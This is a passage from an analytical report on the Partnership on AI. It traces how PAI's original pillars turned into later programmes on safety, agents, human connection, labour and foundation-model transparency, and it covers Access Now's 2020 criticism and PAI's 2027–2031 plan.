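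There is very little to report under this pillar. PAI's product list from about 2021 includes no projects to use AI for education, housing, public health or sustainability. The closest work came in 2024, when PAI set up a steering committee on AI and philanthropy and held a forum for foundations and nonprofits. The committee is meant to guide charitable work that uses AI "for positive social impact", a phrase close to the pillar's wording.

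PAI also developed *Beyond the Code*, a video series produced by the BBC's commercial studio. Its subjects, which include flood protection, cancer screening and inclusive education, fit the pillar. But the series publicised uses of AI rather than creating any, and no evidence of the promised moonshots has been found.

### Access Now's resignation

The sharpest criticism of PAI over whether its guidance changed what companies do came from one of its own Partners, Access Now, an international human rights group that works on digital issues. When it joined, Access Now wrote in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles could only be a first step and that it would push for enforcement and binding safeguards. About a year later, on 13 October 2020, it announced that it was leaving.

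Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that it had hoped to affect corporate behaviour, but "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies", or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for civil society within PAI, although more than half of PAI's members at the time were nonprofits, by VentureBeat's count.

Access Now's second complaint was that PAI's members disagreed so widely that what PAI published was of little use to a group with such firm views. Access Now wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and it accepted that PAI could not adopt that position. This complaint would have stood even if PAI had been very good at influencing companies. PAI works by consensus among members that included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold such technology, and the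 American Civil Liberties Union, which was campaigning against it, so it was never likely to call for a ban.

Terah Lyons replied through VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that PAI had been running programmes for only two years, but that it was already seeing companies make "incremental choices" as a result of taking part. The two examples were thin. Facebook and Microsoft had joined the deepfake contest, which did not require either to change its products. Lyons also said PAI's work on fairness had influenced how some companies dealt with the problem internally, but did not name them.

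On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect, and was not always in the best position to take a stance. PAI had instead published a guide to how the technology works, with questions for policymakers to ask about it. This fits awkwardly with PAI's outright opposition in the same year to PATTERN, a tool used by the government. Two of PAI's founders made facial recognition products, which may not have influenced the decision, but Lyons's explanation does not rule out that it did. Lyons also told VentureBeat that PAI had done no research on how AI concentrates power in technology companies, another subject in which its largest members had a large stake.

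Amazon and Microsoft paused sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during mass protests. VentureBeat did not credit PAI with any part in the decisions.

### Adoption and funding

The Partnership on AI (PAI) has better evidence of its influence for the years after Access Now left. Its timeline lists two examples from 2022. Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on data enrichment, the work of labelling and preparing data for AI systems, which companies often give to low-paid contractors. Meta cited PAI's publication norms when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. The first example is stronger because it concerns how a company treats workers, whereas Meta could have cited the norms without changing its plans.

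The trial of ABOUT ML at Intuit and the case studies on synthetic media also belong here. All of these examples come from PAI, which had every reason to choose flattering ones. They also came after the letter, so they cannot show that Access Now was wrong about what it saw in 2020, but they give some support to Lyons's argument that PAI needed more time.

PAI still relies on the companies for much of its money. In 2025, 53% of its revenue came from corporate sources and 47% from philanthropy. PAI has long said that Partners contribute to its decisions but that no single Partner ever dictates them. The revenue split alone isn't evidence against that, particularly since it doesn't show how much any one company gave.

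## How PAI rearranged its programmes

In 2021 PAI hired Rebecca Finlay as chief executive and adopted a five-year strategic plan, after consulting its nearly 100 Partners. PAI's *Our Process* summarises the plan without mentioning the pillars. The summary describes PAI's goals and how it would choose its work in terms that could apply to almost any subject in AI.

### The 2021 strategic plan

The plan included a theory of change, an account of how an organisation expects its activities to produce the results it wants. PAI said it would measure its success by whether it held meetings that included people at high risk of harm from AI as well as experts, turned what it learned into tools and recommendations, and published regular reports on progress, including changes in what its Partners did. Access Now had resigned the year before because it saw no such changes in the member companies.

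PAI also adopted criteria for choosing topics. A topic suited a large meeting if it was a hard problem on which people from different sectors might disagree, and if AI researchers needed to take part. For longer projects, which PAI calls workstreams, there were four criteria:

- PAI and its Partners should have the skills, data and contacts to make recommendations.
- PAI should have something concrete to say in the public interest.
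- The project should fill a gap in PAI's existing work.
- Partners should commit to the project, for example by funding it, and there should be some prospect of their adopting the recommendations or of policymakers learning from them.

In its 2020 letter, PAI still treated the pillars as the full range of projects it might take on. Under the new criteria, a project did not have to belong to a pillar, and belonging to one did not help it. No group of Partners had ever taken up the social good pillar, for instance, so a project there would have struggled to meet the fourth criterion.

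That criterion could lead PAI to neglect the subjects on which its richest members most need scrutiny, because large companies are unlikely to fund work on subjects they would rather avoid, or to adopt its results. However, PAI does not say that a workstream must meet all four criteria, and foundations can pay for work that companies will not.

The way Partners took part changed too. The fairness working group had 70 representatives. PAI's *How We Work* describes a steering committee as a small group of Partners and other experts whom PAI invites to advise a programme regularly. Other Partners can attend quarterly meetings and workshops, or test PAI's recommendations in their own organisations. The change probably made long documents easier to finish, but it also gave PAI's staff more say over who shaped them.

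### Where each pillar went

Three pillars became programmes with nearly the same names, and a fourth became a programme with a narrower subject. The last column of the table shows the menu on PAI's website in late November 2026.

| Pillar | Programme that followed | Menu entry, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Critical AI | Safety-Critical AI | AI Safety |
| Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI | Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability & ABOUT ML | None |
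| AI, Labor, and the Economy | AI, Labor, and the Economy | AI, Labor, and the Economy |
| Social and Societal Influences of AI | AI and Media Integrity | AI & Human Connection |
| Collaborations Between People and AI Systems | None until 2025 | AI & Human Connection, in part |
| AI and Social Good | None; Philanthropy is the nearest | Philanthropy |

Programmes that kept a pillar's name did not always take their content from the pillar. In the Partnership on AI's *Our Work*, the description of the safety programme follows the working group's 2018 charter instead. The description of AI and Media Integrity, however, includes "content-ranking principles" among its research subjects. Recommendation software, the pillar's original example, ranks content, so it was at least on the programme's agenda, although PAI's best-known media work dealt with synthetic media.

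Several programmes were not based on any of the pillars. Inclusive Research and Design studied what keeps people out of decisions about AI and produced resources to help developers work with the communities their systems affect. It resembled the fairness group's Diverse Voices project, but PAI made it a programme of its own. PAI added a Philanthropy programme in 2024.

In April 2025 PAI launched a programme on enterprises, meaning organisations that use AI, whether or not they build it. According to PAI's *Enterprise AI*, the programme grew out of two PAI workshops, which drew more than 20 organisations and had support from Salesforce, a business software company. A Salesforce executive then joined the steering committee. The subject had no obvious place in the pillars, but it fitted the 2021 criteria well because a Partner had already shown it was willing to support the work.

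PAI announced the first members of its European Steering Committee in December 2025. PAI says the committee's remit includes the EU's rules, audits of AI systems, AI agents and AI companionship, so this regional programme overlaps with most of the others.

### The policy programme

Public policy fits less easily than PAI's other additions with its statement at its founding that it did not intend to lobby. In 2023 PAI held its first Policy Forum, in New York, and formed a Policy Steering Committee. PAI's *The AI Community Must Align on Safety* justified the step by saying that technology companies and lawmakers should not be the only ones shaping safety policy.

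PAI then moved closer to rulemaking. In 2025 it contributed to drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers of these models can comply with the AI Act. In February 2026 it published a call for policymakers and the AI community to protect privacy rights.

None of this necessarily contradicts the founding statement. Advising on a code is different from pressing legislators to pass or block a law, and is close to the role Horvitz had foreseen for PAI's research. A public call on policymakers is harder to reconcile with PAI's later description of itself as not an advocacy organisation, but the call was about privacy, which the sixth tenet already committed members to protecting.

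### The menu changes of 2025 and 2026

Saved copies of PAI's website show that it reorganised its programmes again between November 2025 and May 2026. On 14 November 2025, the site still listed AI & Media Integrity, Safety-Critical AI, and "FTA & ABOUT ML", and linked to the pillars and the tenets. By 14 April 2026, PAI had replaced the first two with AI & Human Connection and AI Safety, and removed the third along with the link to the tenets. By 30 April it had also removed Inclusive Research & Design and the link to the pillars, and by the end of May it had renamed the menu section from "Our Work" to "Research".

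A saved copy of the site can show a version older than the date it was stored, but not a newer one. One copy stored on 30 May still has the link to the pillars, but its newest post is from 5 February. PAI therefore removed the link between 5 February and 30 April 2026.

PAI does not seem to have explained the removal, and a missing link does not prove that it withdrew the page or stopped the work. On 1 May its *Our Work* page still described the fairness and safety programmes under their old names. PAI also kept its tenets in some form after their link was gone, and in its *PAI Annual Report 2025* (2026) it still wrote of upholding "the tenets that guide us". That report sorts the year's publications under human flourishing, inclusivity and trust, and global policy, rather than by pillar.

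PAI's publications show more clearly than its menu what happened to the work on fairness, transparency and accountability. Its *Resource Library*, in a copy from 1 November 2026, lists 17 items from that year. Five are about AI assurance, meaning outside checks on whether an AI system deserves trust, and others deal with what companies should disclose. No title mentions fairness, bias or discrimination. Titles are a crude measure, and PAI had published its guidelines on demographic data only the year before. Still, transparency and accountability seem to have moved into other programmes, while bias, the pillar's main concern, has become less visible.

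### AI and Human Connection

PAI explained why it created AI and Human Connection when it announced the programme in 2025, in *How Can AI Fortify Informed and Connected Communities?* It argued that people now get information from chatbots that feel like companions, and form relationships with systems that also shape what they believe, so misinformation and loneliness could no longer be separate subjects. PAI said the programme would build on AI and Media Integrity and draw on its earlier projects on collaboration between people and AI systems.

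This gave the pillar on people and AI systems a successor of sorts, about six years after the working group published its framework. The people as well as the subject show some continuity. Claire Leibowicz, who wrote the 2019 case study on virtual assistants, co-wrote a 2026 analysis of how AI companies handle suicide and self-harm. But PAI is now more concerned with how the relationship affects the person, whereas the old pillar was mostly about people and AI systems doing a task well together.

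In March 2026 PAI held a two-day workshop on AI and suicide prevention with AI companies, clinicians, researchers, civil society groups and people with lived experience. It is now writing guidance on how general-purpose chatbots should respond to someone in a mental health crisis. According to *AI & Human Connection*, PAI planned to release a first version from late 2026, take public comments and finish in 2027. PAI is using the Synthetic Media Framework, which companies signed and then reported on, as its model. In October 2026 PAI announced psychological well-being as a new area of work and added eight new Partners in mental health.

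### Safety work on agents

An AI agent is a system that acts on a person's behalf. The Partnership on AI's *Agents of Change* (September 2025) compares planning a dinner with a chatbot and with an agent. A chatbot that makes a mistake gives the user a bad list of restaurants, while an agent may book the wrong table. Across many users, such booking errors could hurt the restaurant's profits. The same kind of mistake could be far more serious in banking or health care.

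PAI's safety team therefore started work on a framework for monitoring agents, with a grant from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its first paper covered how to detect failures while an agent is still working, and when organisations should prioritise this. Two policy papers on governing agents followed later that month. In October 2026 PAI published *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, by Madhulika Srikumar and Eric Mibuari.

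The safety pillar started from particular fields, such as medicine. In its work on agents, PAI instead starts from a type of system and considers how much harm it could do wherever people use it. A booking assistant would hardly have counted as "safety-critical" in 2017. Dropping "critical" from the programme's name suits this wider subject, although PAI has not given that as the reason.

### Checking the providers of foundation models

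Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. In 2023, shortly before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, PAI published guidance on releasing them safely. It covered open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. PAI later began tracking what companies disclose after release.

The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 providers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Its researchers, Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. They looked at four practices, which they divided into 19 processes, as Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, explains. They then rated the progress of "practice leaders" and of everyone else between 2025 and 2026:

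| Practice | Leaders | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on how people use the models | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

Usage information has two entries because PAI's web page gives two different ratings for the rest of the field. The main finding is that the public knows more than before about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but not about how common harms and serious incidents are. For example, providers report child sexual abuse material, but how often people misuse the models in other ways is unknown. Providers had also warned of risks to entry-level workers but had published no research on abuse or sourcing in their own labour supply. PAI had issued recommendations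 on that subject in 2021.

This is one of the recent PAI products that most closely resemble the progress reports it promised in the 2021 plan. Seven of the 13 providers are on PAI's 2025 list of Partners, so PAI was partly assessing its own members. But the ratings are for groups of companies, so they don't show whether any single Partner had improved.

### The labour committee

The labour programme has kept its name but now covers broader questions. In 2026 the Partnership on AI set up a 19-member Labor and Economy Steering Committee, which includes the economists Dani Rodrik and Anton Korinek, union officials, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The Heising-Simons Foundation funds the initiative the committee advises.

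In July the committee and its invited guests met in Washington, 46 people in all, about a third of them from industry. The Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes how they worked through two versions of 2030. In the "slow" one, AI disrupts work gradually, and people feel it in shorter hours or unstable earnings. In the "fast" one, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Participants looked for actions worth starting in 2026 whichever version came true, and voted on the most promising.

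In the discussions about the United States, there was support for taxing wealth that AI generates, extending collective bargaining, and expanding public services that don't depend on having a job. Participants disagreed on which tax to use, and some opposed government ownership stakes in leading AI companies. In the discussions about other countries, the strongest objections were to pausing agents already in use. Many participants feared that even the ideas they liked would be too small for the fast scenario.

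The votes do not represent PAI's position. PAI planned to publish separate recommendations after more consultation. If it endorses new taxes or labour laws in them, it will find it harder to maintain its old distinction between informing policy and advocating it.

### The 2027–2031 plan and the Progress Hub

PAI adopted its next strategic plan in 2026. In a summary on its anniversary page, PAI says the plan centres on "trust in the AI value chain", the series of organisations that build, supply and use AI, with particular attention to human connection, well-being and shared prosperity. The plan has five strategic priorities, but the summary does not name them. PAI promised the full text for August 2026, but no copy has been found. It was not in PAI's resource library on 1 November or among the latest posts on its site on 28 November.

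The summary therefore allows only a partial comparison with the six pillars. Shared prosperity continues the labour pillar, and human connection takes in parts of two others. Trust could cover much of safety, fairness and transparency, or only some of it. The summary does not mention social good. The programmes on human connection and labour appear to be the most secure in the new plan.

PAI is also building a Global AI Progress Hub, which it announced on 6 July during a United Nations meeting on AI governance (Partnership on AI, 2026). Organisations will use it to record their work on responsible AI, their progress and the results. PAI will organise the entries around the new strategic plan and expects to open the hub to the public in spring 2027. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will then assess whether the recorded actions are producing results.

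Finlay said the field had enough principles and lacked "proof". The hub's ability to supply it depends on how well the records are checked, since organisations will submit their own and have good reason to leave out failures. PAI calls the annual report independent, and a working group that includes people from outside the partnership will guide its methods. But PAI will run the hub and lead the report, Partners are helping to pay for the work, and some of those Partners will themselves be assessed.
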